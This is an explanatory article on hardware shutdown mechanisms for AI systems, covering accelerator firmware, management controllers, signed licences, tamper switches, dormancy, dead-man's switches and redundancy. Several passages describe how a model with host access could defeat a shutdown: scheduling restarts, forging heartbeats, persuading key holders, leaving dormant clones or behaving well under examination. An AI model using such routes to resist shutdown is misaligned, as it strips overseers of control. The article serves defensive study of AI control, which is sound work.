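# Hardware Keys and Tamper Switches as a Last-Resort Shutdown for AI Systems

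## How AI models run on hardware and how hardware can be locked

An AI model such as a chatbot consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and the programs that combine those numbers with what a user types. These calculations run on specialized chips called accelerators, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs) made by NVIDIA. A model can't run without such hardware, so researchers have proposed using the hardware to shut it down as a last resort. The proposed mechanisms include a wire whose voltage halts the chip, a cryptographic key kept outside the building, a sensor that erases keys when somebody opens the case, and a power cut. The aim is a dormant state in which the model does no computation, its weights may survive, and only someone outside the system can restart it.

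A dormancy key is a secret or signed permission held outside an AI system. Without it, the hardware will not compute or the model's weights stay unreadable. The term is not standard in the literature, where the closest designs have names such as offline licences, off-switches and hardware-enabled mechanisms. Most of these designs exist only on paper or as prototypes. They are appealing because the ordinary way to shut down an AI system is a software command, which the system may be able to ignore or reverse if it has gained control of that software.

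### From stored weights to an answer

One of NVIDIA's recent racks is a fair example of the hardware that runs AI models. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a rack of 72 accelerators spread over a stack of trays. Each tray holds two boards, and each board has two accelerators, two network cards and one general-purpose processor. The processor, together with its memory and operating system, is called the host. Fast links connect all the accelerators in the rack. One network connects the rack to other racks, a second connects it to the internet and to the storage that holds copies of the weights, and a third, separate from both, is used to monitor and manage the machines.

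Before the model can answer, the host has to copy the weights from storage into the accelerators' memory. NVIDIA's H100, one generation older than the accelerators in the rack, has 80 gigabytes of memory in the same package as the chip, according to the company. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion weights, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the model has to be spread over more than ten H100s.

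A user's request then arrives over the network. The host turns the text into numbers, and its driver (the program an operating system uses to control a device) places those numbers and a list of commands in memory that the accelerator can reach. Circuits on the accelerator called copy engines fetch them across the connector between the host and the accelerator. The arithmetic units use the model's weights to compute the answer one word, or piece of a word, at a time. The results travel back the same way, and the host turns them into text and sends it to the user. The host normally keeps supplying commands throughout, so a break anywhere in this loop soon stalls the answer.

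*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traced the traffic between host and accelerator on an H100 server running in NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, which encrypts that traffic. The weights must still be in readable form in the accelerator's memory while the chip works on them.

### Which parts could stop it

Engineers could put a stop at any part of the path, but some stops would be easier than others to undo remotely or through a program on the machine itself.

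| Part | How it could stop a model | What governs it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator circuits | Withhold an operation that the arithmetic needs | Fixed at manufacture |
| Accelerator firmware | Keep the chip from starting, or halt it | Code that the manufacturer can replace with a signed update |
| Host | End the program or cease sending commands | Ordinary software, open to anyone with administrator rights, including remotely |
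| Management controller | Switch the server off | Its own firmware, reachable over a network |
| Network card | Drop traffic between machines | Programmable firmware |
| Power supply | Remove the current | A hand-operated breaker has no software; a network-controlled one does |

Stopping a model from the host is easy. Gu and colleagues note that confidential computing does not guarantee availability, so whoever controls the host can deny service at will. But anyone with that control can also restart the model, and if the model itself has obtained administrator rights, the stop depends on software that it can edit.

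Firmware is the low-level code that runs on a device's small processors. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each NVIDIA GPU has 10 to 40 of these processors. One of them, the GPU System Processor, handles start-up and resource allocation and has access to everything on the chip, including the memory controllers. A shutdown mechanism in firmware could therefore work below the host's operating system. Fixed circuits would be even harder to alter than firmware, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of them on each chip, but they must be designed in before the chip is made.

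The baseboard management controller (BMC) is the closest thing existing data centres have to a remote off-switch below the operating system. It is a small, separate computer inside the server with its own network connection. According to runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research*, it stays reachable when the server is off. Administrators use it to switch machines on and off and to install firmware, as InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) explains.

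The baseboard management controller (BMC) also runs software, some of which is insecure. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security team examined BMC firmware in common use, found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits. The team got from the controller into the host's operating system. It then worked with the firmware's maker on fixes, but in August 2026 runZero reported further vulnerabilities across several major makes. An intruder with control of a BMC could switch a stopped server back on. The standard defence is to keep these controllers off the public internet and on their own management network. For a shutdown, it is just as important that nothing running on the host can reach that network.

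Network cards are also programmable, and Petrie and Aarne consider them a promising place for controls, partly because data-centre operators can swap one maker's card for another's. Blocking the cards would stall a model that spans several racks and cut any model off from its users, but a model small enough to fit inside one server could keep computing.

The remaining option is power. Short of a full power cut, NVIDIA's GPUs already have one input that resembles a stop signal. NVIDIA's *NvmlClocksEventReasons*, a reference for monitoring software, lists a "power brake" that outside equipment such as the server's power supply can trigger, and that cuts the chip's core clock speed by at least half. The brake does engage in deployed servers, and Dell's *PowerEdge* support note on an H100 server lists it as a possible cause of reduced performance. The slowed chip still computes, but the brake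 shows that manufacturers will ship an accelerator with an external line that overrides the speed set by its software.

### What a power cut erases

The accelerator's working memory and the host's main memory are volatile, meaning they hold their contents only while they have power. Persistent memory, such as a disk, a flash chip or a row of fuses burned into silicon, keeps its contents without power. Cutting power to a rack therefore erases the working copy of the model's weights, any half-finished answers and any temporary encryption keys. The stored copy of the weights remains, along with any copies elsewhere, so the host can load the weights again when power returns.

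Operators of large clusters have to be good at recovering from interruptions. Petrie and Aarne report that Meta's training run for the 405-billion-weight Llama 3 used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta still completed the model. A power cut alone therefore only pauses a model. The model stays dormant if something also prevents operators from reloading it: the power stays off, the stored weights can't be read without a key kept elsewhere, or the accelerators won't start without permission.

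A lock needs a little persistent memory of its own. Suppose a chip may perform a set number of operations before it needs fresh permission. If the running count is stored in volatile memory, the owner can reset it by switching the chip off and on. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses counters that can only go up and that survive a loss of power. Because writing to flash memory is slow and wears it out, the paper suggests saving a rapidly changing count at intervals, perhaps hourly, with a capacitor to power one last save if the supply fails. For rare events, such as activating a licence, the chip could burn one fuse each time.

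### Keys, signatures and nonces

In secret-key cryptography, the same key encrypts and decrypts a message, so the sender and receiver must both keep it secret. The method is fast, which suits bulk data. Gu and colleagues found that in the H100's confidential mode, the host's driver and the accelerator agree on one master secret at start-up and derive 44 keys from it, one for each channel and direction.

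Public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public one. The important use for a shutdown mechanism is the digital signature, a short number that the owner computes from a message with the private key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the private key. If the message is changed, the check fails.

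Signatures suit a hardware lock because the chip needs only the public key, and someone who takes the chip apart and reads that key can't use it to forge a licence. In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, the issuer signs each licence with a private key it never shares, and the chip checks the signature against a public key stored in memory that nobody can modify. This protection matters because an attacker who replaced the public key with their own could sign licences that the chip would accept.

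The H100 also has a private key, burned into its fuses at the factory, which it uses to prove its identity. The key must stay secret because another device with a copy could impersonate the chip.

A valid signature does not show that a message is new. An attacker could record a genuine permission to run and send it again a month later, or replay an old stop order and cause a false stop, a shutdown that nobody wanted. One remedy is a nonce, a number used once:

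1. The chip generates a random number and sends it out with its request.
2. The outside party includes that number in the reply and signs the whole.
3. The chip accepts the reply only if the signature is valid and the number matches, and then discards the number.

Counters can also prevent old messages from being reused. The H100's copy engines advance a counter with every encrypted transfer, so an old message no longer matches the current count. O'Gara and colleagues propose numbering licences so that a chip can reject any licence with a lower number than the last one it used. A nonce requires a sound source of randomness and a two-way exchange. A licence counter avoids the exchange but needs persistent memory that the owner cannot reset to an earlier value.

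### Secure boot and the root of trust

A lock that runs in firmware is only as secure as the firmware itself. Secure boot protects the firmware by having each piece of code check the signature on the next before running it. The first code and keys in this chain, which nothing else checks, are called the root of trust, and manufacturers usually fix them in the hardware.

According to Gu and colleagues' reconstruction, a dedicated security processor starts first on the H100. The host's driver package contains the firmware for the GPU System Processor, and the driver passes the first part of that firmware and its signature to the security processor. If the signature is valid, the first part runs, copies the larger second part into the accelerator's memory, checks it and starts it. The host cannot usefully alter the firmware, because a modified file fails the check and the GPU System Processor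 does not start.

Rollback protection stores a minimum version number so that nobody can reinstall an old release that has a valid signature and a known flaw. Key revocation withdraws trust from a stolen signing key. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) quotes an NVIDIA product brief that lists both as features of the H100 NVL. Petrie reasons that rollback protection requires secure persistent memory, and concludes that the H100 has the essential features for a licensing scheme. The inference seems fair, but a product brief is weak evidence, and better evidence is hard to find because NVIDIA leaves much of the design undocumented. Gu and colleagues had to piece their account together from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted traffic.

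The features also vary by part number. Some boards have an external chip that serves as a second root of trust. During a shortage of that chip, NVIDIA offered six of its older Ampere cards without it. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIE Products Without CEC*, those versions kept secure boot and rollback protection but lost key revocation and firmware attestation, a signed report of which code the device is running. A shutdown scheme that relied on attestation would not have worked on them.

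Secure boot verifies who signed the firmware, but the firmware can still contain errors, and whoever holds the signing key, currently the manufacturer, can still change how the accelerator behaves. NVIDIA might be able to add a shutdown mechanism to chips already in use through an update. A thief with the signing key could remove it the same way, at least until NVIDIA revoked the key.

### Protection against tampering

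Someone with physical access to the chip can attack it in further ways. For example, Petrie and Aarne warn that a well-timed electrical disturbance can make a signature check pass when it should fail. A model can't physically handle a chip, so the attacker would be a person, who might be a thief, an owner determined to keep the chip running, or someone acting for the AI system. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has mostly aimed to protect users from outsiders, whereas in these schemes the user may be the attacker.

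Engineers use three terms for the defences, and the differences matter for a shutdown.

- **Tamper-resistant** hardware raises the cost of an attack beyond the means of some attackers, though not all. The H100's in-package memory is an example. NVIDIA leaves it unencrypted because it considers it secure against "everyday physical attack tools".
- **Tamper-evident** hardware does not prevent interference but leaves traces that an inspector can find quickly and cheaply, as a seal does.
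- **Tamper-responsive** hardware (O'Gara and colleagues write "tamper-respondent") detects interference and acts at once, for example by erasing its keys or disabling the chip.

Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient where inspectors have access and nobody needs to prevent misuse immediately. It is also probably simpler to build, since it needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. It is less suited to a last-resort shutdown, because an inspector might not find the broken seal until weeks after someone has bypassed the lock on a dangerous system. A tamper-responsive device could act in time, but it can also act by mistake, and O'Gara and colleagues caution that even a small rate of false alerts per chip becomes an operational problem in a cluster of thousands.

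Accelerators already on sale contain signed firmware, keys stored in fuses and an external line that slows the clock. NVIDIA developed the confidential-computing features to protect its customers' data, and nobody designed any of these parts to keep an AI system dormant if it resists. It remains unclear whether engineers can turn them into a shutdown mechanism that the running system cannot block, and how much that would cost, reduce reliability and create new points of attack.

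## What counts as a dormant AI system

Since operators can reload a model after a power cut, stopping it does not necessarily make it dormant. An AI system is dormant when four conditions hold:

1. The model does no computation.
2. Its weights may survive. Nobody has to delete them.
3. Nothing that the model can write or send ends the state.
4. Waking the model takes an act by someone outside the system.

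A model that does no computation can't write or send anything, so the condition about writing and sending mostly concerns what the model did before it stopped. A model with access to the host could have scheduled a program to restart it, changed the server's start-up settings or left instructions for another AI agent. If any of these is enough to bring the model back, it was idle rather than dormant. A model that emailed an engineer before the stop to ask for a restart would still count as dormant, because it would stay off unless the engineer acted.

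The outside party must also hold something the model lacks. If the model has an operator's password, a restart command sent with that password may have come from the model.

### What other people call it

The established terms closest to "dormancy key" overlap in meaning. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* calls its chip design an "off-switch" and its mechanism a "deadman's switch", because the chip stops unless it keeps receiving authorization. Hall's Scientific American article *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, on a similar idea, a "keep-alive signal" that each chip would have to receive every minute. Policy researchers tend to speak of licences. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) opposes such schemes. It attributes "offline licensing" to the research organization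 RAND, and "operating licenses", which data centres would renew periodically, to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

Both CNAS (2024) and O'Gara and colleagues use the broader term "hardware-enabled mechanisms", which includes mechanisms that only report information, such as a chip's location or how much computing a training run used.

"Kill switch" is the loosest term. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* applies it to any technical means of preventing access to a technology. Forzani (2026), a Princeton thesis, uses it for a circuit that either disables a GPU or slows it down. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reserve it for something that destroys the system, and call a reversible suspension an off-switch. Their off-switch preserves the system's state as well as its weights. The state includes unfinished work held in memory. A sudden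 power cut would erase that work, so a model shut down this way can be dormant without meeting their stricter standard.

Legislators have not adopted that distinction. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require a company that receives an emergency shutdown order to preserve the model's weights.

### How dormancy differs from other interventions

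The bill lists throttling, restricting a capability, suspending a system and shutting it down as separate measures. For a last-resort shutdown, the important differences are whether the model still computes and what it takes to bring it back.

| Intervention | Does the model compute? | What happens to the weights | What brings the model back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Yes, more slowly | They stay in use | Nothing needs to, since it never stopped |
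| Revoking access | Possibly, for whoever still has access | The developer keeps them | The developer reopens access |
| Pausing a process | No | They stay in memory | A software command |
| Powering off | No | The working copy disappears and the stored copy stays | Power and an ordinary restart |
| Dormancy | No | They may survive, readable or encrypted | An act by an outside party |
| Destroying the weights | No | They are gone | Nothing, unless another copy exists |

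In one large-scale case of revoked access, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so it disabled access for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, according to the newsletter writer adakonig in *The Wrong Lever*.

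Some press accounts called the reported order a kill switch, but it did not make Anthropic's models dormant. It restricted who could use them and did not require Anthropic to halt its accelerators. Anthropic also kept the weights, and no outside party held anything the company would have needed to run them.

### Hard cases

A model on a chip held to 1% of its speed is not dormant, because it still computes. Some licensing proposals would slow an unlicensed chip this way instead of stopping it. A task that normally takes an hour would take a little over four days, which might give people time to intervene. But sending a short message or a command to another machine takes very little computing, and 10,000 chips at 1% can still do roughly the work of 100 at full speed.

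There is a reasonable case for throttling as a milder measure than shutdown. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, argue that a full-chip shutdown disrupts harmless work on the same chip, creates a single point of failure and suits only threats that are certain and severe. They propose circuits that restrict parts of a GPU's memory system while it runs. On a simulated NVIDIA A100, cutting a resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%, which still leaves a fifth of the original performance. A slowed system must either take longer over the same work or switch to a weaker model to keep up its pace. Throttling seems useful when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, but less so when people have decided that it must stop.

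A model does no computation while its server has no power, but many servers can start automatically when power returns. If the start-up programs also load the model, it will run again without anyone having decided to restart it. The electricity company is outside the system, but it restores power to the building without making any decision about the model. A model with administrator rights could even have set up the automatic start itself.

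*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes a usage allowance held inside the chip. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, rises when the chip receives a valid licence and falls with each operation. Switching the power off and on therefore removes any remaining permission. The server could restart fully and run its operating system while the accelerator could not compute, so a model could be dormant inside a machine that is switched on.

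Withdrawing the key to a model's encrypted weights prevents the model from being started again, but it does not stop a copy that has already loaded, because the accelerator works on decrypted weights. If someone also clears the accelerator's memory, for example by cutting the power, the model becomes dormant, provided that the key is out of its reach and no readable copy of the weights remains on the machine. The hardware can still run other models. If the key holder loses every copy of the key, the model is effectively destroyed, because nobody can use the encrypted weights left on the disk.

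**A chip with blown fuses.** An ordinary command can't restore a blown fuse. If the fuse permanently disables the chip, no outside party can reactivate it, and the chip is effectively destroyed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) mentions an enclosure that would also destroy a chip on detecting tampering. A fuse that a chip burns only to count licences doesn't disable the chip.

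Destroying the chip does not destroy the model, because the weights are usually stored elsewhere. An operator can load them onto a working chip. If software can do this automatically, the model may be running again before anyone has inspected the damaged chip, in which case the model was never dormant even though the chip is permanently disabled.

**A stopped model with a copy running elsewhere.** The stopped copy can meet all four conditions while another copy is still running, so it would be wrong to say that "the AI" is dormant. Dormancy applies to a particular machine or copy of the weights, and anyone who claims that a system is dormant should be able to say which machines and copies they mean.

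The word "dormant" can cause confusion. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that a hostile system might install "dormant clones" on other devices and return when people relax their controls. Such a clone would count as dormant here only if it could not start without an outside party.

Stopping every copy of a model might not stop an AI agent that uses it. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that feeds the model instructions and carries out its commands. In the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen points out that a harness can switch to another company's model if its own becomes unavailable. He says a harness is 20 to 30 lines of code and concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That seems unnecessary for most incidents. Michael Vermeer of RAND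 says a global cut-off would be almost impossible, but a local one is "probably technically trivial" and could have been enough for the incidents seen so far.

Work the model has already started may also continue. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that other people and systems may have acted on a model's outputs before anyone switches it off. In an example from Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, stopping an agent after it has sent a payment instruction may not cancel the payment. Dormancy prevents further computation by one copy, but someone still has to trace and reverse what it did.

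### Levels at which a stop can act

If a stop applies only to particular copies and machines, the people responding to an incident need to know where to apply it. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published in November 2026, describe this choice in three parts:

- An **intervention level** is a layer at which someone can act, from the chips and buildings up to the software and communications that let an AI system affect the outside world.
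- An **intervention owner** has technical control at that level and can carry out a shutdown order. The owner may not be the company that developed the model.
- An **intervention action** is what the owner does, such as blocking an internet address or disconnecting a chip.

Each level has narrow and broad options. At the network level, an owner can temporarily block one address or sever connections between many. At the infrastructure level, an action can affect anything from one chip to an entire data centre. Broader actions are more likely to disrupt people and services unconnected with the incident.

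The right level depends on what has gone wrong. If a person is misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest options such as blocking the person's address or restricting their access to the model. Stopping an agent that has escaped its test environment without the company noticing may require several broader actions by different owners. To issue a sensible order, people need to know where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive action that will stop it, who controls that action and how to check that it worked.

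Most of these actions do not produce dormancy. Blocking a network address or cancelling a user's account leaves the model computing. Only stopping the hardware, or the program running on it, ends the computation, and the model is then dormant only if something outside its control prevents a restart. A dormancy key therefore belongs at the infrastructure level, where how much it shuts down would depend on how many chips rely on the same permission.

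The other levels are still useful. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists infrastructure-level termination, network isolation and revocation of credentials as alternatives for when an ordinary shutdown fails. Network isolation could limit what a model does while someone locates its hardware, and revoking credentials could prevent an agent from using accounts that remain open after one copy stops.

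### What reversibility buys

The main advantage of a reversible stop is that people should be more willing to use it. The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. An operator who deletes such a model on a false alarm could lose most of that investment, while one who makes it dormant loses only the time until it restarts.

That downtime can still be expensive. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where one is easy to build, because shutting down a system disrupts their operations and weakens their competitive position. Gruetzemacher expects leaders to authorize emergency shutdowns more readily if they know that the harm will be manageable. He is writing about power and communications networks and offers no experimental evidence, but the same plausibly applies to a data centre.

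Reversibility may also make a stop easier to justify in law. Alexander and Simon imagine a future in which the law recognizes some AI systems as persons with a right to continued existence, though they do not think current language models qualify. Under the principle of proportionality, a government must use the least restrictive measure that achieves a legitimate aim. Deleting an AI person to prevent a predicted catastrophe would inflict one grave harm to avoid another, and a court might not allow it. Suspending it would restrict its liberty without ending its existence, and states already restrict people's liberty through quarantine and involuntary commitment. Alexander and Simon compare suspension to dreamless sleep and note that digital systems already stop briefly between clock cycles, which makes an off-switch a "longer-than-usual pause".

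Their argument supports a stop that preserves the system's state, has a time limit, and includes some form of review. A power cut that erased the state, followed by dormancy with no review date, would be harder to defend on these grounds.

Alexander and Simon add that an AI system might accept a suspension more readily if it had a credible guarantee of being restored. They draw on the off-switch game, a mathematical model from 2017 in which a system's willingness to be switched off depends on how much it expects to lose by being shut down. Such a guarantee could make resistance less likely, but a last-resort lock has to work on a system that doesn't believe the guarantee or that cares more about finishing its task than about surviving.

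A reversible stop also preserves evidence. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that received an emergency order would have to keep the weights and the telemetry (the records of what the system did). The government would check compliance through an audit, the telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. With the weights intact, investigators could run a copy on an isolated machine to test whether the dangerous behaviour recurs, though that copy would no longer be dormant. Data held only in working memory is harder to save. A power cut would erase it, but a lock that halts the accelerator and leaves its memory powered might preserve it.

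### What reversibility costs

A person authorized to wake a dormant AI system can be persuaded or forced to do so. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) observes that even an AI system inside a strong software enclosure could use text messages to convince a human to change its environment. A model cannot argue while it is stopped, but dormancy does not erase the messages it sent earlier, and another running copy could argue on its behalf.

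The pressure could also come from people. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* also warns that people may be tempted to keep enjoying a system's benefits instead of shutting it down. The same temptation would apply to restarting it, particularly if customers were waiting and the investigation had found nothing conclusive. A criminal or a government could threaten the key holder or steal the key.

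Restarting too early could undo the benefit of the stop. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which halts an incident, from threat neutralization, which removes its cause. He accepts that a contained system may still exist, but argues that lifting containment before neutralization recreates the original conditions. After an accidental failure, the remedy may be as simple as disabling a faulty link between agents. A system that deliberately deceived its operators is harder to declare safe, because it may behave well while being examined.

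Destroying the weights would prevent anyone from waking that copy, but it would also destroy evidence and make a false alarm much more harmful. It would achieve little if another copy survived. A reversible stop with strict control over waking the system therefore seems better for most emergencies, although destruction is easier to justify if people expect to lose control of the key.

Waking a dormant system would be harder if several independent parties had to approve it, as *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes for the use of its authorization keys. A single corrupt or frightened key holder could not then wake the system alone. But the paper warns that if an attacker destroyed all the keys, the chips would never work again. It recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places, and someone would have to guard each one against theft.

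## Stopping on a signal and stopping when permission runs out

A machine controlled by a dormancy key either runs until the key holder sends a stop signal or stops unless the key holder keeps approving its operation. The second design, called a dead-man's switch, is also used in lawn mowers whose engines cut out when the user lets go of the handle.

The difference matters most when communication fails. An "off" signal cannot reliably reach a stolen chip that sits in an unknown building, shielded and disconnected from the internet. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* gives this as its reason for choosing a dead-man's switch. A chip that needs fresh licences will stop when it no longer receives them, even if nobody knows where it is.

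Engineers in the chemical and oil industries face the same choice. They say a safety system "trips" when it shuts equipment down. An energise-to-trip system must apply power to do this. In a de-energise-to-trip system, current flows for as long as the equipment is allowed to run, and the equipment shuts down if the current is lost. *Energise to trip?*, a set of slides by the safety consultants Foord and Howard, gives the traditional view that de-energising favours safety and energising favours availability, meaning that the plant keeps running.

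### The four steps of a shutdown

Both kinds of shutdown have four steps:

1. **Detect.** A person or a monitoring program notices a reason to stop.
2. **Decide.** Someone with authority, or an automatic rule, chooses to stop the system.
3. **Transmit.** The stop signal reaches the hardware, or permission no longer does.
4. **Act.** The hardware halts.

Industrial safety systems have a similar structure. *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a Norwegian university text (Lundteigen, 2026), divides them into input devices such as sensors and push buttons, a controller that applies the decision rule, and final elements such as valves and circuit breakers.

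Hardware usually makes only transmission and action independent of the AI system's software. A wire and a circuit breaker can work without the host. Detection, however, mostly relies on logs, monitoring programs and the model's own outputs, all of which a model that controls the host could alter. The decision to shut down depends on what is detected. A dead-man's switch has the same weakness, because an issuer who sees nothing wrong will keep renewing the licence.

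People can also fail to act on a clear warning. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, assumes in its guidance that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the correct action about one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, that may fall to one in a hundred. If the operator fails one time in ten and the hardware fails three times in 10,000, the shutdown as a whole fails slightly more than one time in ten. The operator figures are for plant alarms with written responses. Operators could easily fail more often when responding to an ambiguous report about an AI system, so better hardware may add little until someone improves the first two steps.

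Safety engineers try to keep programmable parts out of the last two steps. Lundteigen quotes Norwegian petroleum regulations that require control-centre staff to be able to make an offshore facility safe without relying on its programmable parts. HSE is also wary of motor controls that use programmable digital addressing, because they can fail in ways that are hard to predict. It says the trip signal can normally act directly on the final contactor, the heavy switch that carries the current.

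### What happens when the link breaks

If someone cuts the wire that carries a stop signal, the system keeps running, and the fault may stay hidden until an emergency, when the system fails to stop. A de-energise-to-trip system runs only while its wire carries current, so cutting the wire stops it immediately. This may be a false stop, but the fault is obvious.

Safety standards often favour systems that stop when a part or the power supply fails. Some long machines have a rope that workers can pull at any point to stop the machine. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), the first edition of the international standard for emergency stops, required a broken or detached rope to trigger the stop, though it allowed alternatives in difficult places such as open-cast mines. Lundteigen describes a shutdown valve with a spring that closes it when power fails. She calls such devices fail-safe and accepts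 that they cause more unplanned stops.

The choice also changes which component faults are dangerous. According to figures Foord and Howard cite for relays, which are electrically operated switches, the contacts stay open in 80% of failures, the coil fails in 10%, and the contacts short-circuit in 10%. The first two kinds interrupt the current, so in a de-energise-to-trip system about 90% of relay failures cause a stop and 10% can prevent one. In an energise-to-trip system the proportions reverse. The percentages don't show how often relays fail.

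De-energising does not guarantee a stop, because the part that does the stopping can fail. About 80% of the valve failures that Foord and Howard list leave the valve stuck or letting fluid through. They conclude that the choice between de-energise-to-trip and energise-to-trip is less clear-cut than it first appears, although energise-to-trip systems are more complex and offer more opportunities for error. HSE also describes final elements as often the least reliable part of the tripping process. In an AI data centre, withholding permission would not work if a breaker welded shut or a faulty chip kept computing after its licence expired.

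Regular testing can find such faults. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* distinguishes safe failures, which may cause false trips, from dangerous failures, which may prevent the system from working when needed. With a dead-man's switch, every successful renewal shows that the link works, but not that the chip would stop without one. To test that, the operator has to let a licence lapse on purpose and accept some downtime.

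### Watchdogs and heartbeats

A steady voltage is a poor way to signal approval because if the wire touches a power supply, the voltage stays high and the machine keeps running whether or not anyone approves. A heartbeat, which is a pulse or message sent at regular intervals, avoids this problem. A watchdog timer on the receiving side counts down, restarts after each heartbeat and triggers a response if it reaches zero.

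Lundteigen describes the watchdog in an industrial controller as a separate component that detects when the processor responds too slowly or its clock pulses stop. This helps when a program has crashed or frozen, but a misbehaving AI system may be running normally, and if it controls the host, it can send the heartbeat itself.

For a shutdown mechanism, the heartbeat therefore has to come from outside and contain something the model can't produce, such as a signed licence tied to a fresh nonce. The timer must also be somewhere the model can't reset it or slow it down. Many ordinary watchdogs restart the computer after a missed heartbeat, but here the hardware has to halt and stay halted.

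### How quickly a licence runs out

A dead-man's switch has a delay because the last licence remains valid after the issuer decides to stop. Suppose each licence lasts for a time *T*, and the chip renews it only when it expires. If the decision comes at a random moment, the time left on the current licence is equally likely to be anything from zero to *T*. The chip therefore keeps running for *T*/2 on average and *T* at most. With a daily licence, that is 12 hours on average and up to 24.

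A shorter licence stops the chip sooner but makes it more sensitive to network faults. A chip with a licence of length *T* stops if the licence expires during a network outage of length *L*. The probability of this is *L*/*T* when the outage is shorter than the licence, and 1 otherwise. The table shows the trade-off for a two-hour outage.

| Licence lasts | Average delay | Longest delay | Chance that a two-hour outage stops the chip |
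|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 100% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 100% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 24 hours | 8% |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 7 days | 1.2% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 0.3% |

The top row corresponds to the one-minute keep-alive signal that Nitzberg described. The bottom row is close to the monthly licence that *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests for a cryptography-free variant of its circuit.

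Renewing a licence early reduces false stops but lengthens the delay before an intended stop. If a licence lasts for *T* and the chip renews it every *R*, the chip always has at least *T* − *R* left, so it survives any outage shorter than that. But after the issuer decides to stop the chip, it keeps running for between *T* − *R* and *T*, or *T* − *R*/2 on average. With a 24-hour licence renewed every 12 hours, the chip survives outages of up to 12 hours and takes an average of 18 hours to stop after the issuer's decision.

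More frequent renewal can't remove this trade-off, because the chip can't distinguish a refusal from a broken connection. A chip designed to keep running through a 12-hour outage will also run for 12 hours without the issuer's approval. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends making licences last long enough, such as days, for operators to restore communication. It also suggests planning other ways to deliver licences, including satellite links and hand-carried storage devices. These backups could make shorter licences practical by shortening the outages the chip has to survive.

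Expiry may also depend on how much the chip is used. The paper's usage allowance counts operations, so a chip that performs half as many operations per day takes twice as long to use it up. The 12- and 24-hour figures apply only if the licence measures time or the workload is steady.

An operator could use both methods, with a stop signal for speed and an expiring licence in case the signal fails. Suppose the signal works immediately 99 times in 100, and in the remaining case a daily licence lapses after 12 hours on average. The average delay is 0.01 × 12 hours, or about seven minutes. But one time in 100 the wait is about half a day, and anyone able to block the signal could make that long wait certain. The combination still seems better than either method alone for a last-resort shutdown, provided the operator can tolerate the false stops from both.

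### Using several channels

Redundancy can reduce the chance that one faulty part prevents a stop. Engineers call each separate path from a sensor or button to the stopping mechanism a channel. A voting rule sets how many channels must signal a stop before the mechanism acts. Suppose each channel fails to signal a needed stop with probability 0.01 and, over a period such as a month, trips falsely with probability 0.01.

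This example assumes that each of two channels has a 0.01 probability of missing a stop and a 0.01 probability of tripping falsely, and that the channels fail independently. If either channel can stop the system, a stop is missed only when both channels miss it, which has a probability of 0.01², or 0.0001. But a false trip in either channel also stops the system, so the probability of a false stop is 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. If both channels must agree, the probability of a missed stop is about 0.02 and the probability of a false stop is 0.0001.

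If any two of three channels can stop the system, a missed stop requires at least two failures. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The same calculation applies to false stops.

| Rule | Missed stop | False stop |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Either of two | 0.0001 | about 0.02 |
| Both of two | about 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Any two of three | about 0.0003 | about 0.0003 |

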